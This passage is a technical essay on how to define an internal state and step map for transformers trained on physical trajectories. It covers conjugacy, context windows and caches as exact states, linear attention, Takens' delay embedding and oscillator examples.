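# Defining an internal state space and flow for transformers trained on physical trajectories

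## What a conjugacy test requires and how a transformer computes

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence and predicts what comes next. Most transformers work on text, but researchers also train them on physical trajectories, such as the successive positions of a planet or of a weight on a spring. Accurate predictions don't necessarily show what such a network has learned. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits in 2025. Its predictions were highly accurate, but gravitational force did not show up in its internal representations.

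The exact mathematical notion of conjugacy could settle such cases. Two systems are conjugate when a change of coordinates turns the evolution of one into the evolution of the other. Testing whether a transformer is conjugate to a planet requires a rule of evolution for each and a translation between the two. Physics supplies the planet's rule, but the transformer's is much harder to obtain.

### State, step map and flow

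A **state** is a set of variables that, once known, make the rest of the past irrelevant to predicting the future. For a weight on a frictionless spring, position q and velocity v together form a state. Position alone is not enough, because a weight passing through the middle may be moving left or right. The state space is the set of all possible states, which here is a plane with one axis for q and one for v.

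Choose units in which a full swing takes 2π units of time. A weight that starts in the state (q, v) is then, after time t, in the state

(q cos t + v sin t, −q sin t + v cos t).

A rule like this, which gives the state after any length of time, is a **flow**. In *Introduction to Dynamical Systems Lecture Notes*, Luzzatto (2018) requires that applying a flow for time s and then for time t has the same effect as applying it for time s + t, and that applying it for zero time changes nothing. The spring's flow moves each state around the origin in a circle at constant speed.

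Measurements usually come at regular intervals. The rule f that takes the state at one sampling time to the state at the next is a **step map**, and every flow yields one for each choice of interval. If the interval is a sixth of a swing, the spring's step map is

f(q, v) = (½q + cv, −cq + ½v), with c = √3/2,

and six applications of f bring every state back to where it started.

Instruments often record less than the full state of a system. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025) uses separate notation for states and observations, and gives the example of an oscillator for which an experimenter measures the position but not the velocity. A single recorded position therefore doesn't specify the oscillator's state.

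### Conjugacy and semiconjugacy

Let f be a step map on a state space X and g a step map on a state space Y. The two are **conjugate** if there is a continuous, invertible map h from X to Y, with a continuous inverse, such that

h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x.

Stepping and then translating gives the same result as translating and then stepping.

The spring provides an example. Instead of position and velocity, one can describe it by its present position a and its position one sample earlier, b. Running the flow backwards for one interval gives the earlier position, so the change of coordinates is h(q, v) = (q, ½q − cv). In the new coordinates the step map is very simple:

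g(a, b) = (a − b, a).

Both sides of the conjugacy equation equal (½q + cv, q). Starting from (1, 0), g goes through (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −1) before returning to (1, 0), a cycle of six steps like the original.

The equation also holds for repeated steps, so a conjugacy sends fixed points to fixed points and periodic orbits to periodic orbits of the same length. Both systems must therefore have the same number of each. Luzzatto adds that a conjugacy preserves limit sets, the places where orbits end up in the long run. Michigan State University's *Topological Conjugacy* (2005) lists another preserved property, the existence of an orbit that comes arbitrarily close to every point.

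Conjugacy does not preserve distances. The spring moves in equal steps around a circle in the plane of q and v, but in the plane of a and b the same motion follows an ellipse, with steps of length 1 and about 1.41. Conjugacy does not preserve rates of growth and decay either. Texas A&M University's *Topological conjugacy* gives a family of maps h that link linear systems with different rates. One of them, which squares a number and keeps its sign, turns a system that halves a number at every step into one that quarters it. Two systems can therefore pass a conjugacy test even if one settles down twice as fast as the other.

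How much a conjugacy preserves depends on how smooth h has to be. If h only has to pair states one to one, without being continuous, then doubling and halving are conjugate, as Luzzatto shows, even though doubling sends every nonzero number off to infinity and halving shrinks every number toward zero. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026), which builds a software test around the equation, asks only for a "bijection" in its definition, but the standard notion also requires continuity. If h and its inverse must be differentiable, no two different linear maps of the line are conjugate. *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues, 2023) states that linear systems are conjugate exactly when their eigenvalues (the factors by which they stretch or shrink along special directions) agree, but this rule assumes that h is linear. Halving and quartering have different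 eigenvalues but are still conjugate under the standard notion.

This tolerance is mostly welcome for a neural network, since we don't expect a network to store position in metres along its first coordinate. Godara and colleagues argue that comparing the shapes of trajectories is a poor substitute for testing conjugacy, because it compares the curves a rule produces, not the rule itself.

A **semiconjugacy** satisfies the same equation, but h only has to be continuous and cover all of Y, so it may merge several states into one. For the spring, h could keep the phase of the swing and discard its size. Every state except rest then becomes an angle, and g turns the angle by 60 degrees. Between a transformer and a spring, a semiconjugacy is more plausible than a conjugacy, since the transformer works with far more than two numbers, most of which may have nothing to do with the spring. A semiconjugacy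 is also easier to find, because every system is semiconjugate to a system with a single state that never changes. How informative a semiconjugacy is therefore depends on the system it maps to.

### From trajectory to prediction

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation. Most of the models relevant here keep only the decoder half of that design, which produces a sequence one element at a time. The decoder's input is a context window, a finite sequence of past observations encoded as tokens.

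One way to make tokens is to divide each coordinate's range into bins. In Vafa and colleagues' planetary model, as Liu and colleagues describe it, each coordinate runs from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and falls into one of 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. Each bin has a vector of 768 numbers that starts out random and changes in training, so the network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. It learned this only partly. The best linear readout of the coordinate from the trained vectors reached an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, and a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. Using fewer bins makes the layout easier to learn but the predictions less precise. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) uses 256 bins for a damped oscillator.

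The other way is to multiply the raw coordinates by a learned matrix, without binning them. Nearby positions then have nearby vectors from the start.

Either way, the network keeps one vector per token, and every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the **residual stream** and notes that its axes have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give the same behaviour. Some layers are feed-forward and transform each token's vector separately, while the others use attention.

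**Attention** moves information between tokens. From each token's vector an attention layer computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update a given token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query u with the key k_j of every token j up to and including itself, and turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one:

weight_j = exp(u·k_j/√d) / Σ_i exp(u·k_i/√d),

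where d is the length of the keys. The output is the average of the values under these weights, which a further learned matrix maps into the residual stream. A mask blocks later tokens, so no prediction can draw on the future. Each layer runs several such operations, called heads, side by side.

Because the weights are positive, a weighted average cannot subtract. It therefore cannot compute the spring's next position, which is a − b, the present position minus the previous one. Duthé and colleagues tested a transformer with a single attention head, no feed-forward layer and no direct path from input to output. It reproduced a damped oscillator whose next position depends on the last two with coefficients of the same sign. When they softened the spring so that the signs differed, the transformer failed. Adding a second head fixed this, so the limit applies to the toy model but not to ordinary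 transformers.

A single attention layer also processes the earlier tokens as an unordered collection, and a planet's direction of motion can't be determined without their order. Designers therefore add a **position encoding**, a vector that depends on the token's place in the sequence. Vaswani and colleagues used sines and cosines of different frequencies and found that learned vectors worked about equally well.

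After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a prediction of the next observation, either as a probability for each bin or as a coordinate. Training adjusts the weights to make these predictions accurate.

The mask prevents a new token from changing the keys and values of earlier tokens, so software can store them instead of recomputing them. This store is the **cache**. The planetary transformer in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) has 12 layers, a width of 768 and a context of 999 rows. If its keys and values have the full width, as in the standard design, a full cache holds about 18 million numbers, while the state of one planet in a plane has four.

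### The contrast with recurrent networks

Before transformers, the usual network for sequences was the recurrent network. It keeps one hidden vector of fixed size and updates it at each step from the previous hidden vector and the new input:

u_t = G(u_{t−1}, y_t).

The past can affect the output only through u_{t−1}. The hidden vector is therefore a state of the network by construction, whether or not it is related to the state of the planet, and G is the rule that updates it.

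Vaswani and colleagues gave up this recurrence because it forces a computer to work through a sequence one step at a time. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training sequence in parallel, and each token can draw directly on any earlier one. A decoder can still be described as a recurrent network. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one whose hidden state has no size limit, and *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) replaces the hidden vector with the cache, using an update that appends the new keys and values. This works formally, but a state that grows with every observation is awkward to match to the state of a planet, which always has four numbers.

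### Driven and free-running mode

The conjugacy equation requires a step map g that takes only a state. Even a recurrent network does not yet have one, because its rule G also takes an outside observation y_t.

In **driven mode**, also called teacher forcing, the network receives the true observation at every step, as it does in training. These observations keep the network on the correct trajectory. If a network merely copied the spring's last two positions into its activations, those activations would follow the map g(a, b) = (a − b, a) perfectly, even if the network's predictions were worthless. A match found in driven mode may therefore reflect the input more than the network.

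In **free-running mode** the network receives its own predictions as input, so small errors feed back and grow. Liu and colleagues, for instance, gave their models the first 50 points of an orbit and had them generate the next 50. Error growth is worse for continuous coordinates, whose predicted values can drift without limit, whereas binning restricts each prediction to a fixed set of values. Adding noise to the contexts during training made the continuous models much more robust, and they then predicted better than the binned models at every amount of data tested.

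Whether the model has a step map also depends on how it picks its next token. Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, sample the token from the predicted probabilities, so the same context can have several successors, and the model defines transition probabilities rather than a step map in the strict sense. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, the planetary transformer receives 32 frames and generates 128 more, always taking the most probable valid token, which makes the evolution deterministic.

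### The missing map

Suppose, then, that a transformer runs freely and deterministically. The conjugacy equation h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) still needs a g, and the architecture does not name one. What a transformer computes is a function of the form

y_{t+1} = F(y_{t−n+1}, …, y_t),

with n observations going in and one coming out. A step map has to return the same kind of object that it takes, or nobody can apply it twice.

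One way to fix this is to take the whole window as the state and slide it forward by one observation. Another is to take the cache. The residual stream of the latest token does not play the same role as the hidden vector of a recurrent network, although both are single vectors of fixed size. The next token starts from its own embedding and gathers the past layer by layer through the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Two histories could therefore in principle produce the same residual vector at some layer and still lead to different vectors one step later. Duthé and colleagues also note that transformers have no internal representation that anyone has explicitly matched to the physical state.

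It is also unclear which notion of time g should follow. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) treats the passage of data from layer to layer as a dynamical system, with depth as time. Redman and colleagues apply conjugacy to the way a network's weights change during training. Both are legitimate dynamical systems, but neither follows the planet's motion through time, because a planetary transformer runs all twelve layers within a single prediction and its weights stop changing once training ends. Comparing the network with the planet requires choosing variables that change from one observation to the next, then deriving an update rule for them from the architecture, fitting one to recorded activations, or training the network to have one.

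## The context window and the cache as exact states

The most direct way to define a step map for a transformer is to treat its entire input as the state, which requires no assumption about what the network has learned.

### The window map

Take a full window of n observations, oldest first, and let F be the function that the network computes from it. In free-running mode, one step replaces the window (y₁, …, yₙ) with

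Φ(y₁, …, yₙ) = (y₂, …, yₙ, F(y₁, …, yₙ)).

This **window map** drops the oldest observation and appends the prediction. Two runs that reach the same window have the same future. The description is exact if the network produces a single prediction and the software recomputes it from these n observations at every step.

*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) applies the window map to a transformer with 8,304 weights that learned the logistic map, which sends x to rx(1 − x). The training trajectories had r between 2 and 3, where x settles to a constant, and the network received r as a separate token. When the window holds a single observation, the window map is an ordinary function of one number, and its cycles can be found by solving equations. As r rises past 3, the true map settles into a cycle of two values, then four, then eight. The transformer's map went through the same doublings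 up to a cycle of 128, although its training data contained no cycles.

The transformer's first doubling came at r = 2.969 instead of 3. Between these two values, the true map settles to a constant while the transformer alternates between two numbers. A conjugacy preserves periodic orbits, so the two maps are not conjugate there, even though the transformer reproduces the overall pattern well. With several observations in the window, the same network defines a map in several dimensions, and the researchers calculated cycles only for the one-observation case.

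Language models fit the same scheme. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) treats them as autoregressions, which predict the next value from a fixed number of earlier ones. That number is the length of the context window, typically around 100,000 tokens. For models that sample their tokens, *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) replaces the step map with its random counterpart, a Markov chain with finitely many states. The forecasting model that Bao and colleagues sample from is such a chain, and its window holds the 512 most recent tokens.

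Binning also makes the number of possible windows finite, so a deterministic run must eventually return to an earlier window and repeat itself from then on. There are usually too many windows for anyone to observe this. But a binned transformer can't be strictly conjugate to the spring, because any continuous map from the spring's plane into a finite set of separate points is constant. At best, the conjugacy equation holds approximately, at the scale of the bins.

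The window map also depends on the decoding rule, which picks the next token, and the context manager, which decides which tokens the network reads. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) defines a transformer system as the network together with these two components. If the manager replaces old text with a summary whenever the window fills up, the system can only do computations that need constant memory. If it instead slides the window along a string and appends new tokens at the far end, the available memory grows in proportion to the input. The state is then the whole string, which may be much longer than the window.

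In driven mode, the true observation replaces the prediction, and the window becomes (y₂, …, yₙ, y_{t+1}). This is an input-driven system whose update does not involve F, so an untrained network would go through the same windows as a perfect one.

### The cache as a state

Most software keeps a cache instead of recomputing the whole window. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes the cache for a single attention head as one matrix of keys and one of values, and each new token adds a row to both. In a planetary transformer with 12 layers and full-width keys and values of 768 numbers each, every token adds 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers to the cache.

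Sagawa (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, notes that the cache C, unlike the last token's final vector, has a recursive update:

C_t = φ(C_{t−1}, y_t).

In free-running mode, a complete state consists of the cache and the latest prediction, which the network has not yet processed. One pass through the network turns this pair into a longer cache and a new prediction.

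The cache never stops growing, so it can never return to an earlier state, and the system has no fixed points or periodic orbits. The spring returns to its starting state after six steps, so a transformer with a growing cache is not conjugate to it, even if all the transformer's predictions are perfect. A semiconjugacy is still possible, because h need not depend on the older rows.

As long as the software drops nothing, the cache contains no information beyond the observations, since the network computes every row from them. For a spring with one position per token, the caches that can arise after t observations form a set of at most t dimensions inside a space of 18,432t dimensions. If a researcher adds random noise to the keys, the resulting cache almost certainly corresponds to no sequence of positions. The network's behavior from that cache is a property of the network with no counterpart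 in the spring.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) use a looser variant for language models in *Chaos in reason*. Their state is a window of hidden vectors, and each step discards the oldest vector and appends a new one. This update is exact only if the window includes the vectors of every layer, because each layer computes the new token's vector using the earlier tokens' vectors at that layer. Jaca and colleagues then follow only the newest token's vector, which is convenient for measuring how fast nearby runs diverge but is not a state by itself.

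### Two ways to drop old tokens

To keep the state at a fixed size, the software has to discard something. It can discard the whole cache, slide the window by one observation and recompute everything, which gives the window map. Or it can keep a rolling cache, deleting the oldest rows and leaving the rest unchanged. Oren and colleagues describe a transformer with a capped cache as a recurrent network with a bounded state.

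A rolling cache and a recomputed window give different systems, even with identical weights and windows of the same length. Consider a network with two layers and a window of three tokens. The second-layer key of token 3 depends on tokens 1 and 2 through first-layer attention. When token 4 arrives and token 1 drops out, a rolling cache keeps this key, so token 1 still affects the output at token 4. Recomputing the window produces a new key for token 3 from tokens 2 and 3 alone, which removes the effect of token 1.

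DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, calculate that each layer moves such traces forward by at most n − 1 positions, so in a network with m layers the newest vector can depend on tokens up to m(n − 1) positions back. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), in *Mistral 7B*, built a language model that uses this effect, with 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, for a theoretical reach of about 131,000 tokens. Its cache has a fixed number of slots, and each new token overwrites the oldest.

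The last n observations are therefore not a state of a rolling-cache transformer. The last m(n − 1) + 1 observations determine its entire cache, if the run is at least that long and the position encoding causes no complications. So the rolling system is also an autoregression on observations, but its window is much longer than n.

DeLise and Cromelin tested how much five trained language models use cached information from outside the current window, with a cache of 512 tokens. Each prompt contained a secret code followed by filler text, and the model had to pick the code out of four candidates. When the code had just left the final window but its cache entry was still available for the last step, all five models scored 100 percent with a rolling cache. With a recomputed window, the models averaged 24.4 percent, about the level of guessing.

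One token later, the code's own entry was gone too. The rolling-cache scores were 32 and 47 percent for two Qwen models, 82 for Llama 3.1 8B, 97 for Mistral 7B and 100 for Muse Glimmer 30B. In a version with a longer introduction to the code, Mistral and Glimmer still reached 89 and 96 percent after the code had moved ten tokens past the edge of the window, while both Qwen models were near chance. These were text models on an artificial task, and a model with a low score may have failed to use a trace that was still there. But the high scores prove that the last 512 tokens alone don't determine what a rolling-cache model does next.

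A rolling cache can also ruin a model that worked well without one. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with a rolling cache of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Keeping the first four tokens of the text along with the newest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Attention weights must add up to one, and the model had learned to put surplus weight on the first few tokens, whatever they were. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks still gave a perplexity of 5.60. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) also reports a catastrophic loss of performance without the first few tokens. Jiang and colleagues found, however, that a rolling cache did no harm in Mistral, whose architecture already limits attention to a sliding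 window.

When the first tokens are kept, their cache entries never change during a run, so they act as fixed parameters of the step map that updates the rest of the cache. In a planetary model, the rule of motion could then depend on where the planet was when the recording began. Xiao and colleagues' line-break result suggests that this dependence may be weak, but they tested text, not orbits.

### Positions and partly filled windows

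The conjugacy equation compares two rules that stay the same over time, but a transformer's rule may change during a run. Until the window holds n observations, the network applies one function to a single observation, another to two, and so on. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* uses whatever observations are available until the window fills. Some runs may end before then. Liu and colleagues' test orbits, for example, end after 100 points, so a model whose window holds more than 100 would never apply the window map to a full window.

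Cui and colleagues pad short inputs with a special token so that every input has length n. If the software replaces the padding with observations one by one, a single step map formally covers the whole run. However, the state space becomes larger because it must include partly padded windows, which correspond to no stretch of the physical trajectory.

Position encodings cause a similar problem, but only for some ways of running the model. If the software recomputes the window, it can number the observations from 1 to n every time, starting with the oldest, so F is the same function at every step. Sagawa makes this point by distinguishing an observation's place in the input from the external time. Alcalde, Widhalm and Yılmaz (2026), in *Time-Delayed Transformers for Data-Driven Modeling of Low-Dimensional Dynamics*, use a particularly simple scheme that attaches to each observation its place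 in the window divided by n.

With a cache, the update rule can depend on time. If the network adds a position vector to each token, as in Vaswani and colleagues' original design, and the numbering continues throughout the run, the same positions of the spring produce different activations at step 500 than at step 5. Adding the step number to the state restores a fixed rule, but the step number never returns to an earlier value, so this again rules out periodic orbits.

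Encodings that depend only on the distance between tokens avoid this. Rotary encoding, for example, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so position affects their dot product only through the distance between them. Xiao and colleagues store the keys before this rotation and number the tokens by their place in the cache. If the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 when the model reaches token 9, those seven tokens and token 9 get positions 0 to 7. Once the cache is full, its step map no longer depends on time.

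### Linear attention

Some attention layers have a state of fixed size without discarding anything outright. In the attention weights, linear attention replaces the exponential exp(u·k_j/√d) of query and key with a product φ(u)·φ(k_j), where φ is a fixed function whose outputs have positive entries. The layer's output is then

Σ_j (φ(u)·φ(k_j)) v_j / Σ_j φ(u)·φ(k_j).

Since φ(u) is the same in every term, one can take it outside the sums. What remains of the past is a matrix S and a vector z, which follow the rules

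S_t = S_{t−1} + φ(k_t)v_tᵀ and z_t = z_{t−1} + φ(k_t).

The layer needs no list of earlier tokens. As Duthé and colleagues recount, Katharopoulos and colleagues showed that this recurrence is exact and that its memory use doesn't grow with sequence length. With 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 64 numbers in each key, value and φ(k), the state has about 600,000 numbers. Ordinary attention has no exact recurrence of this kind, because no finite list of features reproduces the exponential.

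A fixed size is still not enough for a conjugacy with the spring. The entries of φ(k) are positive, so z grows at every step and never returns to an earlier value. The recurrent models in Sagawa's comparison have a more suitable form. A linear state-space model updates its hidden vector by h_t = Ah_{t−1} + By_t. If A shrinks old contributions and the input repeats every six steps, h approaches a six-step cycle. In Mamba, a related design, A and B depend on the current observation. The output also depends on that observation, so the full state consists of h and the latest observation.

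*Tensor Cache* (2026) combines the two kinds of memory. It applies ordinary attention to a recent window and, when a token leaves the window, writes the token's key and value into a fixed-size matrix like S. The window's cache and the matrix form a bounded state, though the matrix doesn't preserve individual keys and values. Researchers who want a transformer with an exact, compact state can train one of these designs. For a transformer already trained with ordinary attention, the exact states are still the context window and the cache.

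### Three exact predictors of one oscillator

Both are usually far larger than the physical state. A long window can be worthwhile when the observations are noisy, because old measurements then still add information. Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026), in *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, prove that, for a class of noisily observed processes, the error from using only the last M observations shrinks exponentially as M grows. A noiseless spring needs only two positions. With the sampling interval of a sixth of a swing, its positions obey

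x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t−1).

Now suppose that a predictor reads four positions. Consider three linear predictors, whose coefficients multiply the positions from newest to oldest:

| Predictor | Coefficients | Extra eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Contracting | 1, −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| Expanding | 1, 0.21, −1.21, 1.21 | 1.1 and −1.1 |

All three are exact on every true trajectory. To see why, define the defect

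d(t) = x(t) − x(t−1) + x(t−2),

which measures how far three successive positions break the spring's rule. On a true trajectory it is always zero. Each predictor has the form

x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t−1) + k·d(t−1),

with k equal to 0, 0.25 and 1.21 respectively. They add different multiples of the defect to the correct answer, and when the defect is zero it makes no difference which multiple they add.

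The window map of a linear predictor is a matrix. Alcalde and colleagues write out its form: all rows but one shift the observations by one place, and the remaining row contains the coefficients. Its eigenvalues are the numbers λ for which x(t) = λᵗ satisfies the prediction rule. Substituting this into the three rules gives polynomials that must equal zero, and each has the spring's own polynomial as a factor:

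- Forgetting: λ⁴ − λ³ + λ² = (λ² − λ + 1)λ²
- Contracting: λ⁴ − λ³ + 0.75λ² + 0.25λ − 0.25 = (λ² − λ + 1)(λ² − 0.25)
- Expanding: λ⁴ − λ³ − 0.21λ² + 1.21λ − 1.21 = (λ² − λ + 1)(λ² − 1.21)

The common factor has the roots ½ ± i√3/2, which have length 1 and correspond to a turn of 60 degrees per step. The other factor supplies the extra eigenvalues in the table, which govern windows that no true trajectory produces.

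A four-point window contains two successive defects. The formula for x(t+1) implies that d(t+1) = k·d(t−1). Over two steps, the forgetting predictor removes every defect, the contracting predictor cuts each defect to a quarter of its size, and the expanding predictor enlarges each one by 21 percent.

The three predictors respond differently to a small error. The window (0, 1, 1, 0), oldest first, lies on a true trajectory, and the next position is −1. If the oldest entry is changed to 0.1, the forgetting predictor still returns −1 because it ignores that entry. The contracting predictor returns −0.975 and gradually settles into a true oscillation close to the original one. The expanding predictor returns −0.879, and within fifty steps its defect exceeds 11, although the original oscillation never exceeds 1.2. Even without a deliberate error, a rounding error of one ten-millionth in the expanding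 predictor would grow to size 1 in about 170 steps.

### Extra dimensions and behaviour off the data

No two of these window maps are conjugate on the full four-dimensional space. The forgetting map sends windows that differ only in their oldest entry to the same window. A conjugacy pairs states one to one, so it cannot link this map to the contracting or expanding map, which both have inverses. The contracting map brings every window towards rest or a six-step cycle, whereas the expanding map sends every window with a defect to infinity. Conjugacy preserves this long-run behaviour, so these two maps are not conjugate. All three maps have exactly the same periodic orbits, so counting cycles would not distinguish them.

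The windows without defects form a plane, and each window map carries this plane into itself. On this plane, the three maps are identical. They are also conjugate to the spring there, because the two newest positions determine the whole window and follow the rule g(a, b) = (a − b, a). So whether these predictors have the same dynamics depends on which windows the test covers.

None of the three can be conjugate to the spring on the full space, because no continuous map with a continuous inverse exists between a four-dimensional space and a plane. The same holds for every window of more than two positions, however good the predictor is. A failed conjugacy test on full windows is therefore not evidence that a transformer has learned the wrong physics.

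Switching to a semiconjugacy solves the problem of dimension but not that of behaviour off the data. For each of the three predictors, let h send a window to the pair

(x(t) − k·x(t−2), x(t−1) − k·x(t−3)).

This pair follows g exactly from any starting window. For the expanding predictor, h cancels precisely the parts of the motion that grow. The predictor is semiconjugate to the spring on the whole window space, even though its forecasts diverge after even a tiny disturbance.

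Training on clean trajectories can't separate the three either, because each has zero error, but adding noise to the contexts can. If every position in the window carries independent noise of variance σ², the variance of the prediction error is σ² times the sum of the squared coefficients. That sum is 2 for the forgetting predictor, 1.69 for the contracting one and 3.97 for the expanding one. Training with noise thus favours the contracting predictor, which probably helps explain why noisy contexts made Liu and colleagues' continuous planetary models much more robust.

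A real transformer is not linear, so the derivatives of F with respect to the observations in the window replace the coefficients, and they vary from window to window. Its predictions are also never quite exact, so in free-running mode it always drifts at least slightly off the true trajectories. A low one-step error does not guarantee that this drift stays small. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* reports that, between training steps 6,000 and 10,000, the logistic-map transformer's mean squared one-step error outside the training range fell from 0.0011 to 0.00024, while the distance between its long-run distribution of values and the true one rose from 0.030 to 0.087. This mismatch between one-step and long-run accuracy also occurs with a single observation, so extra window dimensions can't explain it. A transformer with a long window therefore faces this difficulty as well as the one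 that the three predictors illustrate.

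## When an activation determines the physical state

The oscillator's true trajectories occupy only a plane in the space of four-position windows. An activation vector that the network computes from such a window therefore needs only two dimensions to represent any point on that plane. It can determine the full physical state even if the network never receives a velocity as input.

### Takens' theorem

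Suppose that a physical system is deterministic and reversible, so that its present state s fixes its past as well as its future. If an instrument records m(s), the state also fixes the last n measurements:

W(s) = (m(s), m(f⁻¹(s)), …, m(f⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾(s))),

where f⁻¹ is the step map run backwards. W is the **delay map**. When a network reads a full window of clean measurements, each of its activations has the form A(W(s)) for some function A, so the activation is a function of the physical state. It determines the state if no two states share an activation.

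Floris Takens answered this question for W in 1981. *Learning strange attractors with reservoir systems* (Grigoryeva, Hart and Ortega, 2021) gives a version of his theorem in which the states form a smooth space of dimension d that is compact (roughly, bounded and with no missing limit points), and f and its inverse are twice differentiable. For a generic measurement m, mapping each state to its window of 2d + 1 measurements is then an **embedding**, which makes a smooth one-to-one copy of the state space and has a smooth inverse. The theorem also requires that only finitely many states have a period of 2d or less, and that at each state with a period below 2d, the derivative of f around the whole cycle has distinct eigenvalues.

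The number 2d + 1 comes from counting possible collisions. Sauer (2006), in *Attractor Reconstruction I*, divides the state space into about ε⁻ᵈ small boxes of width ε, which form about ε⁻²ᵈ pairs. With n independent measurements, the chance that a given pair overlaps in the copy is about εⁿ, so the chance of any overlap is about εⁿ⁻²ᵈ, which goes to zero with ε if n is greater than 2d. Takens showed that n successive readings of one instrument can replace n different instruments. The counting also works for chaotic attractors (the sets on which chaotic motion settles), many of which have a fractional dimension.

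The conditions on short cycles exclude some sampling intervals. If an experimenter measures the spring once every half swing, the readings alternate between q and −q, and no window of them, however long, can determine the velocity. At this interval every state has a period of at most two steps, so the theorem does not apply. With six measurements per swing, only the state of rest has a period of four or less, and the theorem guarantees that five positions are enough. Two are enough in this case, so 2d + 1 positions are sufficient but not always necessary.

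"Generic" means that the suitable measurements form an open and dense set, so an arbitrarily small change can turn an unsuitable measurement into a suitable one. A particular instrument may still be unsuitable. For example, a meter that records the total energy of a frictionless spring always gives the same reading, so its readings don't determine the spring's position and velocity.

When W is an embedding, it is a conjugacy between f and the rule that updates the windows. If A is also one-to-one on the windows of true trajectories, the activation a(s) = A(W(s)) has its own step map, which recovers s from the activation, applies f, and computes the activation of the new state. In driven mode, the conjugacy between f and this step map holds whatever the network predicts, so the network passes some conjugacy tests even if its predictions are wrong.

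### Decodable, one-to-one and smooth

Researchers usually look for a physical state in a network by training a decoder, a second model that estimates position or velocity from the activation. If a decoder recovered every state exactly, no two states could share an activation. But real decoders are only approximately right, and their scores are averages, so a good score doesn't rule out two states sharing an activation.

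For example, suppose an activation stores the spring's position exactly but moves the velocity 0.1 closer to zero, so that every velocity between −0.1 and 0.1 becomes zero. For a swing of size 1, the best decoder has an R² of 0.9996 for the velocity. But the states just before and just after a turning point, with velocities of 0.05 and −0.05, share an activation, and their next positions are about 0.54 and 0.46. Because the same activation has two different successors, no exact step map exists on these activations, despite the nearly perfect decoding score.

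Decoding the state from an activation also doesn't show that the state determines the activation. If the activation contains measurement noise or the step number as well as the state, a decoder can ignore the extra information, but the activation is no longer a function of the state. The decoder may then provide a semiconjugacy from the network to the spring, but not a conjugacy.

If the state space is compact, an activation that is a continuous, one-to-one function of the state is enough for standard conjugacy, because the inverse is then automatically continuous. The inverse may still not be smooth. For example, if an activation stores v³ instead of v, the map from state to activation is one-to-one, but its slope at v = 0 is zero, so its inverse has infinite slope there. Grigoryeva and colleagues note that when the map and its inverse are both smooth, the map preserves both the eigenvalues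 at fixed points and the Lyapunov exponents, which are the average rates at which nearby trajectories separate.

Even a smooth embedding may be a poor copy of the physical state. *Stabilizing Embedology* (Eftekhari, Yap and colleagues, 2016) points out that Takens' theorem keeps distinct states distinct but does not describe how good the copy is. An activation that stores the velocity divided by a billion is an embedding, but a little noise would erase the velocity.

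### One attention head as an autoregression

All the transformers that Duthé and colleagues studied have one layer. The simplest is the single-head model that failed on a softened spring. It reads two positions, and an output weight w multiplies the head's weighted average. Apart from a constant, the prediction is

w·α₁·x(t) + w·α₂·x(t−1),

where α₁ and α₂ are the attention weights. Since both are positive, this is an autoregression whose two coefficients have the same sign.

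The oscillator has a mass of 1 kg, and the model receives 25 positions per second. At a stiffness of 2000 N/m, the exact coefficients are −0.4352 and −0.9802. A negative w can produce both, and the trained model's output had a clear peak near the natural frequency of 7.12 Hz. At 500 N/m, the exact coefficients are about 1.24 and −0.98, which no value of w can produce. The model's output still oscillated, but without a distinct peak at the correct frequency of 3.56 Hz. The second head fixed this because the two heads' output weights, 1.087 and −1.244, had opposite signs.

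The sign of the first coefficient depends on the sampling rate as well as on the spring. It is negative when the mass completes between a quarter and three quarters of a cycle between samples, and positive when it completes less than a quarter. At 50 samples per second, the coefficient for the stiff spring would be positive, so the single head would have failed on that spring too.

A longer window can also remove the obstacle. In the frictionless spring with six samples per swing, any six successive positions add up to zero, so

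x(t+1) = −(x(t) + x(t−1) + x(t−2) + x(t−3) + x(t−4)).

One head can compute this exactly by giving all five positions equal weight and using an output weight of −5. For the soft spring of 500 N/m, a window of four positions would be enough, with most of the weight on the two oldest. The failure therefore occurs only with a single head and a very short window.

### Two masses seen through one

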